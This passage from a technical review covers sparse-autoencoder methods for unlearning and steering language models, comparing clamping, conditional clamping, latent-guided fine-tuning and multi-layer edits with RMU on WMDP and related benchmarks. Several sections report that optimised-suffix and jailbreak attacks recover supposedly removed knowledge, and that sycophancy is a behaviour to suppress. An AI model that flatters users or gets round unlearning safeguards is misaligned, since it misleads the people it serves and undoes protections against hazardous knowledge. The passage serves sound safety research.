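Farrell and colleagues clamped sets of 10, 20 or 50 latents at layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B, which made the model unlearn a large share of the questions. They compared clamping with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a fine-tuning method that trains the model to have meaningless activations on hazardous text and unchanged activations elsewhere. At similar levels of unlearning, clamping harmed MMLU performance more than RMU did, but raised the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text less. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the edits would have to improve a lot before the approach could compete with fine-tuning.

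### Removing knowledge or pushing the model elsewhere

Zero-ablation may have failed because other latents also carried the knowledge, in which case the selection was incomplete. Or the model may not have needed the latent for this question, and the negative clamp worked only because it pushed in the opposite direction. The clamp's success fits both explanations. The detailed evidence against zero-ablation comes from one latent and one question, so zeroing a complete set might still work, as it largely did for the gender latents in SHIFT.

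The edit seems to have pushed the model towards an answer, because a model that had simply lost the fact should spread its probability over the four options, and this one became almost certain of C. It was still right in five of the 24 orderings of the options, close to the six expected from guessing, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Farrell and colleagues point out that destroying knowledge and replacing it with something false are different outcomes, and they leave open which is easier or more desirable.

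They also tested whether the direction of the edit matters by waiting for a selected latent to fire and then clamping a randomly chosen latent in its place. On Gemma-2 2B, this unlearned much less and raised the loss more, so the selected directions mattered. On Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. In that model, the selected latents apparently served only to detect the right tokens, and any large disturbance at those tokens was enough to cause unlearning.

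A latent can thus determine where an edit applies, what the edit adds, or both. Activation rankings are suited to choosing latents for the first role, and attribution to choosing them for the second.

### Clamping under a condition

Two papers from 2025 kept the large negative values but restricted where they apply. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) edited the base version of Gemma-2 2B at layer 7. They used harmless biology texts as the retain set, so their rule for choosing latents favours those for dangerous biology over those for biology in general.

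The first variant, Clamp Prime, clamps a latent only when its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. The best version clamped five latents to −300, all with labels about viruses, epidemics or respiratory illness. But the published list of its edits contains ordinary clamps with a threshold of zero, so its result is not evidence that the higher threshold helps.

The second variant, Refusal Clamp, uses different latents for detection and editing. If any of ten selected latents exceeds 0.05, the edit leaves it unchanged and sets a different latent, labelled as related to refusal, to −500. Accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, which is close to guessing. This is odd, because a negative value should make refusals less likely if the label is right. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the edited model with an optimised suffix on one question, it produced gibberish. The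 most likely explanation is that the ten latents detect the subject and setting the other latent to −500 disables the model, whatever that latent represents.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, apply the condition to the whole input:

1. Compute ρ, the share of the input's tokens on which at least one selected latent fires.
2. Compare ρ with a threshold τ, set at the 95th percentile of ρ on the retain set.
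3. If ρ exceeds τ, clamp all selected latents at −c on every token, including tokens where they were silent. Otherwise change nothing.

The edit then leaves a history text that mentions an epidemic once unchanged, but applies the full clamp throughout a text about viral genetics. By construction, about 5% of the retain texts still trigger the clamp.

Muhamed and colleagues compared clamping with and without the condition, using latents selected in the same way. Unconditional clamping to values beyond −100 removed the biology answers but also lowered MMLU accuracy. With conditional clamping, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% of the original and unlearning was at least as good. Much of the damage that Farrell and colleagues found therefore seems to come from clamping latents on isolated tokens in harmless texts, not only from a bad choice of latents.

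However, the MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not biology. For the cybersecurity test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the computer science questions with biology. An edit that removed the model's ability in the entire subject could therefore have scored just as well. This is plausible because, in a further experiment, they picked 20 latents by searching Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology", without using any target texts, and still did better than RMU.

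In another test, they fine-tuned the model on two closely related sources, the Harry Potter books and a fan encyclopaedia about them, and then tried to remove only the books. The score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the encyclopaedia rose from 35.3 to 37.1. A condition on the whole input can evidently separate some closely related texts, though the books and the encyclopaedia may also have differed in style.

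### Latents as training targets

Clamping a latent doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) adds that clamping distorts the model's internal representations. It instead uses latents to guide fine-tuning, as other papers do in different ways.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model so that the selected latents stop firing on the target texts. Two other loss terms penalise changes to the activations on the retain texts and keep the model's writing coherent. The latents' activations can't fall below zero, so the training pushes them towards zero, the value that had no effect in the bat question. The training can still succeed because the new weights may also change other latents on the target texts, so success doesn't show that the selected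 latents contained all the knowledge.

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the edit a more specific destination. To make a model forget a person such as Stephen King, they train it to treat the name as it treats an unfamiliar one. The method builds on a finding by Javier Ferrando and colleagues that some latents fire mostly on names the model knows and others mostly on names it doesn't. For each latent, they compute

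sᵢ = pᵢ(known names) − pᵢ(unknown names)

where pᵢ is the share of names on which the latent fires. Latents with sᵢ above 0.4 form the set K, and those below −0.4 form the set U. The loss for the person's name is

L = Σ max(zᵢ + c, 0) over K + Σ max(c − zᵢ, 0) over U

where zᵢ is the input to the latent's activation function at the last token of the name, and c = 1. The loss reaches zero once every latent in K has an input of −1 or less and every latent in U has one of at least 1, so training has no reason to push further. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the true statements ever less likely, has no such stopping point and often ruins the model.

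The edit's target state also occurs without intervention whenever the input contains an invented name. This makes the edit less likely to produce strange activations than a clamp at −500, although the loss controls only the latents in K and U.

The table compares these methods with RMU. All figures are percentages. "Target" is accuracy on what the model should forget, and "retained" is accuracy on other questions.

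| Study, model and edit | Target, before | Target, RMU | Target, latents | Retained, before | Retained, RMU | Retained, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B, Clamp Prime | 58.6 | 31.5 | 29.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 55.2 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B, Refusal Clamp | 58.6 | 31.5 | 27.2 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 53.5 |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B, unconditional clamp | 100 | 50.0 | 59.2 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
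| Muhamed and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B, clamp with input test | 100 | 50.0 | 29.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 68.3 | 34.5 | 30.9 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuning | 55.3 | 27.8 | 29.7 | 55.3 | 48.8 | 54.5 |
| Yamashita and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 81.1 | 56.9 | 46.8 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Yamashita and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B, fine-tuning | 80.1 | 73.9 | 57.1 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 82.2 |

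The rows are not directly comparable. Muhamed and colleagues count only questions the model had answered correctly in every order, which is why they start at 100%. The last two rows cover facts about 100 real people, and a model without that knowledge should score near zero on them, not 25%.

The rows for Ashuach and colleagues best show the side effects on biology, because their retained questions come from school and college biology. On Llama, RMU lowered accuracy on these questions by 9 percentage points, and the latent-based method lowered it by less than 3. The latent-based method affected the model's writing about the subject more than its accuracy. Fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, though RMU lowered it further, to 0.56. The latent-based method's advantage over RMU was smaller on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

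Yamashita and colleagues' method made models forget more than every alternative they tried at similar retention. With jailbreak prompts, however, the Llama model still answered 56.3% of questions about the forgotten people correctly, down from 82.4%. In a separate test, they trained until the models answered few or none of the target questions. Words related to the person were as easy to read from the name's activation vector after gradient ascent as before, but they were much rarer after the authors' own method. By this measure, their method also weakened the knowledge inside the model.

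### "Look But Don't Touch"

Image generators show where in an image a latent detects a concept, which allows a more direct test of whether that latent is also a good place to edit the concept. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) used latents for objects in four dictionaries, including those from SAeUron and SAEmnesia and a guided autoencoder (G-SAE) that also learns from concept labels. The usual edit pushes the activations against the selected latents' directions. At a typical strength, it moved between 19 and 84% of the activation values outside the distribution found in unedited images, depending on the dictionary.

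Their alternative, patch embedding replacement, uses the latents only as detectors:

1. Mark every image patch on which a selected latent exceeds its average activation.
2. Also mark the patches next to these.
3. Replace each marked patch's activation vector with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image at the same step.

Every vector in the result then comes from the generator itself. The table gives percentages for removing objects in Stable Diffusion.

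| Dictionary and edit | Object removed | Other objects intact | Styles intact | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, negative multiplier | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia, negative multiplier | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE, negative push | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 43.1 |
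| G-SAE, replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 22.5 |

A vision-language model detected artefacts such as grey blobs in only 2% of unedited images. It probably missed many artefacts, because in a sample of 150 images, people saw them in 90.7% of those edited with SAEmnesia, compared with the 39.5% that the model had flagged. After replacement, people saw artefacts in 10.0%.

The SAeUron and SAEmnesia edits also lose the error term, which could cause some of the artefacts. This loss can't explain all artefacts, because the G-SAE edit keeps the error term and still caused artefacts in 43.1% of images.

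The G-SAE rows matter most for judging selections. Of the three dictionaries in the table, G-SAE removed objects least reliably with the usual negative push but most reliably with replacement. A comparison using only negative pushes would have ranked its latents last for removal, even though they were the most useful for finding the object.

Replacement can't compensate for latents that detect the object poorly. With a dictionary for SDXL-Turbo, it reduced artefacts from 61% to 8% of images but removed the object in only 14.4%, about the same as the negative push. Replacement also depends on the width of the margin around the detected patches. Without a margin, replacement with SAeUron's latents removed the object in 49.1% of images instead of 85.4%. The object can also be recovered. After an attack that optimised a few extra words in the prompt, removal with SAeUron's latents fell to 28.3%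 with replacement and 34.2% with the negative multiplier.

This edit would be harder to apply to text. A patch of grass can replace part of a horse, but replacing a word's vector with that of another word in the sentence would introduce the other word's meaning. The closest equivalent is perhaps Yamashita and colleagues' use of unfamiliar names, since they also specify what should replace the concept.

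### Strength and selection together

Muhamed and colleagues' own analysis shows why the best latents for one edit may not be the best for another. Suppose that the output responds to latent i in proportion to its activation, with a sensitivity kᵢ. The average effect of each edit, measured as the change in the model's predictions, is then proportional to

kᵢ × average of fᵢ² for zero-ablation

kᵢ × average of (fᵢ + c)² for clamping at −c

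Take two invented latents, one with activation 10 and sensitivity 1, and one with activation 2 and sensitivity 9:

| Edit | Activation 10, sensitivity 1 | Activation 2, sensitivity 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 100 | 36 |
| Clamping at −20 | 900 | 4,356 |
| Clamping at −500 | 260,100 | 2,268,036 |

The order reverses once the clamp is strong. At −500, an activation of 10 rather than 2 changes the effect by only about 3%, so the effect depends almost entirely on the sensitivity, which a ranking by activation doesn't measure. Muhamed and colleagues rank latents by squared activation and clamp them to values as low as −500. Their ranking can still work well because it also determines which inputs trigger the edit.

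The size of an edit also depends on the number of latents. If their directions are at right angles, clamping 50 silent latents at −100 moves the activation vector by 707 units, while clamping five moves it by 224. Comparing a rule that selects 50 latents with one that selects five at the same clamped value therefore compares a large edit with a small one. In their search over settings, the best unconditional clamp used five latents at −200 for biology and ten at −500 for cybersecurity. With the condition on the whole input, the best settings were 20 latents for biology and 30 for cybersecurity, both at −500. When the condition leaves most harmless texts unedited, an editor can use more latents and stronger values.

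Comparing selection rules at a single edit strength can also hide differences between them. Baker's four rules for choosing latents to remove objects from images scored almost the same when a probe set the strength, and differed clearly only when Baker searched for the best strength for each rule. The probe-set edits were apparently too weak to reveal the advantage of the better selections.

An editor can reduce this problem by testing candidates with the intended edit from the start. On Gemma 2B, Farrell and colleagues took the 20 latents with the highest attribution for each question, clamped each at −20, and kept those that changed the answer without spoiling too many answers to unrelated questions. The resulting sets had slightly fewer side effects than those from the frequency rule. But a latent that must be clamped at −50 to work would have failed this test, as would one that works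 only in combination with others.

A fair comparison of selection rules therefore lets each rule use its own best strength and number of latents, and compares the results at the same level of side effects. To keep side effects comparable, Muhamed and colleagues reported each method's lowest WMDP accuracy that left at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. The settings also need to be tested on questions that were not used to choose them. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method, chose among them on half of the questions, and reported accuracy on the other half.

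## Ablating latents in several layers at once

Most of the edits described so far change the activations at a single layer. Other layers can still supply the concept, so such an edit can fail even when the editor has chosen the right latents and strength. SHIFT ablated latents throughout a six-layer model and removed gender so thoroughly that retraining did not bring it back. In larger models, editing several layers means choosing from many more latents, and every edit changes the inputs to later autoencoders.

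### How a concept survives an edit

Suppose someone ablates a volcano latent at layer 10 on the word "Etna". Later layers may recompute the concept from what remains in the activation vector, such as the name itself. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, may also bring the concept in from another word, such as "lava", on which the volcano latent did not fire. Danilov and colleagues suspected something like this in Gemma-3-4B, where ablating a single latent rarely worked.

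For example, suppose that "Etna" has 4 units of the volcano concept after layer 10, and that layers 11 to 20 normally add 1 more but rebuild 3 if the concept is missing after layer 10. Suppose also that layers 10 and 20 each have one latent that captures the concept exactly.

| Edit | Units after layer 10 | Units arriving at the layer 20 edit | Units after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 5 |
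| Zero at layer 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero at layer 20 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Zero at both, using current activations | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Zero at both, using activations from an unedited run | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Zeroing only at layer 20 also removes the concept from this token. But by then, the ten layers in between have been able to use the concept and copy it to other tokens, so editing both layers blocks more of its effects. The second edit has to use the latent's activation measured after the first edit. Subtracting the 5 units measured in an unedited run would remove too much and act like clamping the latent to a negative value.

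Steering adds a fixed amount, so it cannot adjust in this way. Adding −2 units at each of four layers leaves a total push of −8 after the last one, unless the layers in between undo some of it. Steering at several layers therefore requires a smaller strength at each.

### Why editing every layer is not a simple cure

Measuring the current activations, which already include the edit at layer 10, can also introduce errors at layer 20. The layer 20 autoencoder was trained on unedited activations, and the edited ones may be unlike any in its training data. Its latents may then fire when they shouldn't or fail to fire when they should, and an edit based on them carries the error into the next autoencoder's input.

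The number of choices also grows with each added layer. An editor who picks one latent from each of 26 dictionaries of 16,384 latents has about 4 × 10¹⁰⁹ combinations to choose from. If the editor knew which latents in different layers stand for the same thing, choosing one in any layer would determine the rest, leaving only about 16,384 chains of matching latents to compare.

### Matching latents by their activations

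One way to find such chains is to look for latents in neighbouring layers that fire on the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for the 12-layer model GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They used 10 million tokens to measure, for every pair of latents in neighbouring layers, how strongly the activations correlated and how often one latent fired when the other did. The SAE dictionaries had about 300,000 latents in total, which form more than 6 billion such pairs.

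Some latents continue almost unchanged across layers. For example, a latent for panic in layer 0 has a counterpart in each of the next five layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. But when Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.95, more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart, and in the later layers about 80% had none. A less strict threshold would find more matches.

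Balcells and colleagues suggest that latents without a counterpart in the next layer may have split or merged with others. They found no sign that these latents had moved into that layer's error term, where no edit to a latent could reach them. In one chain, a layer 2 latent fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent in layer 4 specialises in evidence in court. An editor who followed the chain to the layer 4 latent would miss the other uses. In an example of merging, a layer 2 latent for Estonia almost never fires unless two layer 1 latents do, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

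Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the earlier latent causes the later one to fire, which a correlation does not show. They set the earlier latent to zero on inputs where both fire and measured the change in the later one. The correlation only weakly predicted this change, so ablating a latent may not silence the latent that correlates best with it in the next layer.

### Feature flow

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match latents without running the model on any text. Because all layers share one residual stream, a concept that passes through a layer unchanged should keep roughly the same direction. If all decoder directions have length 1, the match for a latent with direction d is the latent k in the other dictionary with the largest

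d · dₖ

Several latents can share the same match, unlike in Li's one-to-one pairing. Laptev and colleagues use the matches to trace where a latent comes from:

1. Start with a latent in the dictionary for the residual stream after some layer.
2. Find its highest cosine with any latent in three other dictionaries: the one for the residual stream before the layer (s_R), the one for the output of the layer's MLP (s_M) and the one for the output of its attention (s_A).
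3. Compare the three values. If only s_R is high, the layer probably passed the latent on. If s_R is high and so is s_M or s_A, the layer probably modified it. If s_R is low but s_M or s_A is high, the layer may have created it. If all three are low, its origin is unclear.
4. Move to the match in the previous layer and repeat. The links form a flow graph, which can run from the first layer to the last.

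They compare only neighbouring layers because a concept can change a lot across several layers. For example, they traced a latent for particle physics in layer 24 of Gemma-2 2B back through the model. The corresponding latent in layer 7 had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its match in the previous layer, a latent for dark matter. The MLP had apparently added the subject of measurement to an existing physics latent.

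Laptev and colleagues tested the links by sampling active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18, removing the contributions of their matched predecessors and checking whether the latents still fired. Removing the closest match stopped the later latent from firing far more often than removing a random one of the five closest. But in most cases they had to remove all the active predecessors, including those in the MLP and attention outputs, to stop it. Many latents kept firing even then, so something outside the graph must have been producing them. A flow graph can therefore omit some of the routes by which a concept survives an edit.

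### One layer or all layers up to it

Laptev and colleagues then used flow graphs to suppress a theme, which they called scientific concepts and entities. They picked ten latents by their labels on Neuronpedia, one in layer 3 and the others in layers 18 to 24, and built flow graphs from them to find related latents in other layers. Gemma-2 2B had to continue the sentence "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". GPT-4o mini rated each text for coherence and for the presence of the theme, and the score was

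(1 − presence of the theme) × coherence

They compared editing the graph's latents at one layer with editing all its latents from layer 0 up to that layer (a cumulative edit). Each edit multiplies a latent's contribution by a factor r, where r = 0 is zero-ablation. Cumulative edits scored best, and their scores depended less on the exact value of r. Cumulative edits also scored better than editing only the ten original latents.

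Laptev and colleagues suggest that removing a theme early lets later layers restore general linguistic information. They connect this to self-repair, described by Thomas McGrath and colleagues in 2023, in which language models compensate for damage to their internal processing. If so, self-repair would help keep the edited text fluent, but it could also restore the theme. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

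The evidence for cumulative edits is limited. It comes from one theme and one prompt, and the advantage appears only in charts. The cumulative edit also changes more latents, so part of its advantage may come from the number of latents rather than their spread over layers. An experiment could control for this by editing the same number of latents at one layer. When Laptev and colleagues amplified themes instead, cumulative edits usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent.

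Flow graphs may be more useful for predicting side effects. Sviatoslav Chalnev and colleagues found that strong steering with a layer 12 latent for London made Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions. This isn't apparent from the latent's label, but its ancestors in earlier layers have labels related to fashion. An editor who checked the graph first could have predicted the result, although Laptev and colleagues already knew the result when they built the graph.

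### Training each dictionary on what is new

If later layers mostly carry forward what earlier ones contain, separate dictionaries spend many latents on the same information. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, avoid some of this repetition by training each later autoencoder only on what an earlier layer cannot predict. For two layers with activation vectors h₁ and h₂, they fit a matrix A and a vector c on 500,000 tokens so that

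h₂ ≈ A h₁ + c

The remainder is

r = h₂ − (A h₁ + c)

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reconstruct h₁ and another learns to reconstruct r. With a hat for reconstructions, the later activation vector is then

ĥ₂ = A ĥ₁ + c + r̂

With more than two layers, each one uses the reconstruction from the layer before it in the chain.

At the second layer, the method subtracts the prediction A ĥ₁ + c from the incoming vector, and the later autoencoder encodes the remainder. If an edit at the first layer changes the second only in the way that A predicts, the subtraction cancels the change, and the later autoencoder receives the same input as before the edit. If the layers in between rebuild an ablated concept, the rebuilt part should appear in the remainder, and the later autoencoder may have a latent for it.

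Poduval and colleagues trained ordinary and residualised autoencoders (ReSAEs) with 65,536 latents per layer for Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. They replaced the activations at several layers with their reconstructions in a single run of the model and measured the rise in cross-entropy, the model's average prediction loss. If Δ(S) is the rise from replacing all the layers in a set S, and Δ(l) the rise from replacing layer l alone, the interaction is

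I(S) = Δ(S) − sum of Δ(l) over the layers in S

If replacing one layer raises the loss by 0.5, replacing another raises it by 0.6, and replacing both raises it by 0.8, the interaction is −0.3. The joint increase is smaller than the sum because the two replacements lose some of the same information.

On Pythia, the ordinary autoencoders had large negative interactions, especially when few latents were active per token. The damage from different layers overlapped, so ablating latents in several layers together did less damage than the sum of the single-layer ablations. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active latents per token, the interaction was much closer to zero. This makes the joint damage easier to predict from single-layer tests, but it does not make the damage smaller.

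The total damage on Gemma-2-9B is therefore more informative. Replacing four, five or seven layers raised cross-entropy by 0.743 to 1.093 with ReSAEs and by 1.591 to 2.371 with ordinary autoencoders. These increases multiplied perplexity by about 2 to 3 and about 5 to 11, respectively. When each ReSAE instead received activations from an unedited run, cross-entropy rose by only 0.026 to 0.058, so nearly all their damage came from errors carried from one layer to the next. On Pythia, ReSAEs did better only with 160 or 320 active latents per token, while ordinary autoencoders did better when very few were active.

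These runs involved no ablation, so all the damage came from losing the error terms. Adding the error term back at every layer avoids this damage with either kind of dictionary, so the results matter most for edits that write back only the decoder's output. Poduval and colleagues used SCR and TPP to test separately whether ReSAEs have better latents to ablate.

### A budget in total or per layer

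"Ablate the best 20 latents" is ambiguous when there are several dictionaries. It can mean the 20 with the highest scores across all of them, or the top 20 from each. With Pythia's four dictionaries, the second reading allows 80 latents. It also requires taking latents from every layer, including any with no good candidates.

Poduval and colleagues report both versions for SCR, which scores how well an ablation stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted property. The table gives the results on Pythia-1.4B, averaged over several values of n. A negative score means the ablation made the classifier worse.

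| Active latents per token | Ordinary, n in total | Ordinary, n per layer | ReSAE, n in total | ReSAE, n per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.032 | −0.012 |
| 80 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.002 | −0.040 |
| 160 | 0.035 | −0.013 | −0.022 | −0.124 |
| 320 | 0.011 | −0.043 | −0.007 | −0.077 |

Ordinary autoencoders did better in all eight comparisons. Poduval and colleagues suggest that ablating latents in several ReSAEs together also removes information that the classifier needs. But all of these scores are poor compared with the 0.86 that SHIFT's ablation on the much smaller Pythia-70M would score by the same formula.

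Allowing n latents per layer lowered the score in every case, for both kinds of dictionary, even though it allowed four times as many ablations. Because the number of latents and their spread over layers changed together, the table cannot show which of the two lowered the score. Comparing 20 latents in total with five in each of the four layers would separate the two effects.

The ablation budget can change which method scores higher. On seven layers of Gemma-2-9B, ablating n latents in total gave a TPP of 0.121 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.118 for ReSAEs. TPP is higher when an ablation damages the intended class more than the others. Ablating n latents per layer gave 0.220 and 0.252, but took seven times as many ablations, so reporting only those scores would make both methods look more efficient than they are.

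### CircuitSteer

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, combine matching by activation with matching by direction. Their method uses latents from several layers but steers with them instead of ablating them:

1. Link two latents in successive dictionaries if both have an activation above 1.5 on the same input and the cosine between their decoder directions exceeds 0.10.
2. For each link, subtract how often it occurs on contrasting prompts from how often it occurs on prompts with the target behaviour. Discard links with a difference of 0.05 or less, and keep at most the 30 best.
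3. At each layer, average the directions of all latents that belong to a remaining link.
4. Add λ times this average to the activations at every layer involved, with a negative λ to suppress the behaviour.

They used dictionaries at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For toxicity, they measured the fall in a classifier's average toxicity score on continuations of prompts from the web. For sycophancy, they measured the fall in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion. They counted a result as valid only if perplexity stayed between 0.01 and 1.5 times its original value.

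At its best valid strength, CircuitSteer reduced toxicity by 0.113 on Gemma and 0.128 on Llama. It reduced sycophancy on Gemma by only 0.057, but none of the other eight methods achieved a valid reduction of at least 0.02. On Llama, it reduced sycophancy by 0.156, less than prompting the model (0.202) or a method that edits 20 attention heads (0.356).

### Alignment or more layers?

To test whether CircuitSteer's results come mainly from using several layers rather than from choosing aligned latents, Saadatinia and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition (CAA) at the same layers. CAA adds the difference between the mean activations on two sets of examples, and uses no latents. On Gemma, with λ = −3, CircuitSteer reduced toxicity by 0.040 with one layer and 0.086 with four, and perplexity stayed slightly below its original value. CAA reduced toxicity by 0.101 with either one layer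 or four, but perplexity was 1.31 times the original with one layer and 6.37 times with four.

They conclude that more layers help only if the directions are aligned. However, CAA with one layer reduced toxicity more than CircuitSteer did with four, at a perplexity that counts as valid. CAA's result may have stayed at 0.101 because little toxicity was left to remove. The two methods may also make edits of different sizes at the same λ. CircuitSteer averages several directions, which shortens the vector unless they all coincide, while CAA's vector can have any length.

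A second test varied the strength for each method. At its best valid strength, CAA at CircuitSteer's layers reduced toxicity by 0.232, twice as much as CircuitSteer did. But only two of the seven strengths were valid for CAA, compared with all seven for CircuitSteer, so CircuitSteer is easier to adjust. CircuitSteer also did better on sycophancy, the harder task, where CAA had no valid result except at strength zero.

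CAA differs from CircuitSteer in more than alignment, so changing one part of CircuitSteer at a time is a more direct test. The table shows the reduction in each behaviour at one fixed strength per model. A dash means perplexity was outside the valid range.

| Version | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
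| No alignment condition | 0.088 | — | 0.073 | 0.093 |
| Only opposed directions | 0.046 | — | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Random projection for the autoencoder | 0.062 | — | — | — |
| One layer | 0.057 | — | 0.090 | 0.193 |

The alignment condition helped in three of the four columns, but toxicity on Gemma fell more without it. Using several layers helped on Gemma but not on Llama. On Llama, one layer did as well on toxicity and clearly better on sycophancy, with perplexity at 1.04 times the original instead of 1.49. These results contradict the claim by Saadatinia and colleagues that all the components are necessary. A dash may also mean only that a version needed a different strength.

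Two results suggest that the toxicity test is easy to pass. On Gemma, replacing the trained autoencoder with a random projection still achieved most of the full method's reduction in toxicity. On Llama, the full method reduced toxicity but also lowered perplexity to 0.12 times its original value, and very low perplexity can mean that the model is repeating itself.

### Choosing the layer for each token

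An editor who changes only one layer still has to decide which, and the best choice may differ from token to token. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose it by attribution. If hₗ is the activation vector at layer l and p is the probability of the next token, the score of the layer is

sₗ = hₗ · ∇ log p

where the gradient is with respect to hₗ. This estimates how much log p would fall if someone zeroed the whole vector. For each token, the method selects the layer with the highest score, and a single autoencoder learns from the selected vectors. Zeng and colleagues also standardise the scores across layers so that layers with large gradients don't dominate. But this shifts and scales all of a token's scores in the same way, so the same layer still comes first.

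On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with layers 3 to 11 as candidates, the choices were spread widely. Layer 11 received 17.8%, layer 3 received 15.4%, and each layer in between received roughly 8 to 10%. RouteSAE, an earlier method that learns which layer to choose, picked layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. It trains its selection rule and the autoencoder together to minimise reconstruction error, so Zeng and colleagues argue that the rule favours the layer that is easiest to reconstruct. That objective does not measure a layer's influence on the output, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to where an edit would be effective.

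Individual latents varied less in layer than the tokens did. For 87 of 100 latents, all the examined activations came from a single layer. Latents for a meaning shared by different words were active earlier than might be expected, with about three quarters of their activations in layers 3 to 5. An editor who looked for them only in later layers would have missed most of them.

Zeng and colleagues also steered with latents that fire more on helpful or on harmful answers. GPT-4o compared each edited answer with the original one:

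| Edit | Better answer expected? | ScopeSAE preferred | RouteSAE preferred | TopK preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify helpful latents | Yes | 62.5% | 46.0% | 26.0% |
| Suppress helpful latents | No | 35.0% | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| Amplify harmful latents | No | 35.7% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Suppress harmful latents | Yes | 62.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

Only ScopeSAE's results moved in the expected direction all four times. With 50 prompts for each latent and direction, the standard error for a single latent is about 7 percentage points. The edits also write the decoder's output back into the model, which alone lowers the prediction loss for ScopeSAE but raises it for TopK and RouteSAE. The comparison with the original answers therefore includes the effects of both steering and reconstruction, which may explain why GPT-4o never preferred TopK's edited answers more than half the time.

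Choosing one layer per token still lets later layers rebuild a concept that the edit removed, as any single-layer edit does. The attribution score also measures how much the whole activation vector matters for the next token, so the layer with the highest score may not be the one where a particular concept is easiest to remove.

### One dictionary for several layers

Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, make matching unnecessary by learning one dictionary for several layers together. The encoder reads the activation vectors x₁, x₂ and so on from all of these layers, and each latent has one activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer:

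f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₗ = cₗ + f₁d₁ₗ + f₂d₂ₗ + …

A crosscoder could use a single latent to represent the panic latents that recur across GPT-2's layers. To ablate it, an editor would subtract fᵢdᵢₗ at each layer l, where fᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢₗ is its direction at that layer. A budget of 20 latents would then have only one meaning.

The activation fᵢ depends on all the layers, so it isn't available when the model reaches the first layer that needs editing. The editor can run the model once without edits to compute fᵢ, then run it again to subtract the contributions. But in the second run, the first subtraction also weakens the concept in later layers, so subtracting the full recorded amount there removes too much, as in the last row of the invented example. The later subtractions would have to be smaller, by an amount that depends on how much of the concept the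 model rebuilds.

Zeng and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the same nine layers of Llama but did not include it in their steering test, so the available comparison provides little evidence about how well crosscoder latents work in edits. Only 8.8% of the crosscoder's latents ever fired on the evaluation texts, compared with 97.0% for a TopK autoencoder at one layer. The latents that did fire were about as interpretable, with an average rating of 4.16 out of 5 against 4.15. An editor would have far fewer latents to choose from, though the low usage may be partly due to a short training run of about 100 million tokens.

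## How much of the failure is due to selection

An edit can fail because the editor chose the wrong latents, because the dictionary has no good latents for the concept, or because no edit to the activations would produce the behaviour. A better ranking corrects only wrong choices. If the dictionary has no suitable latents, the editor needs another dictionary, and if no edit to the activations works, the editor has to write a prompt or fine-tune the model. A single low score fits all three causes, but comparisons can separate them:

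| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong latents | Two selection rules, with the same dictionary, concepts and type of edit | The new rule does much better than the old one |
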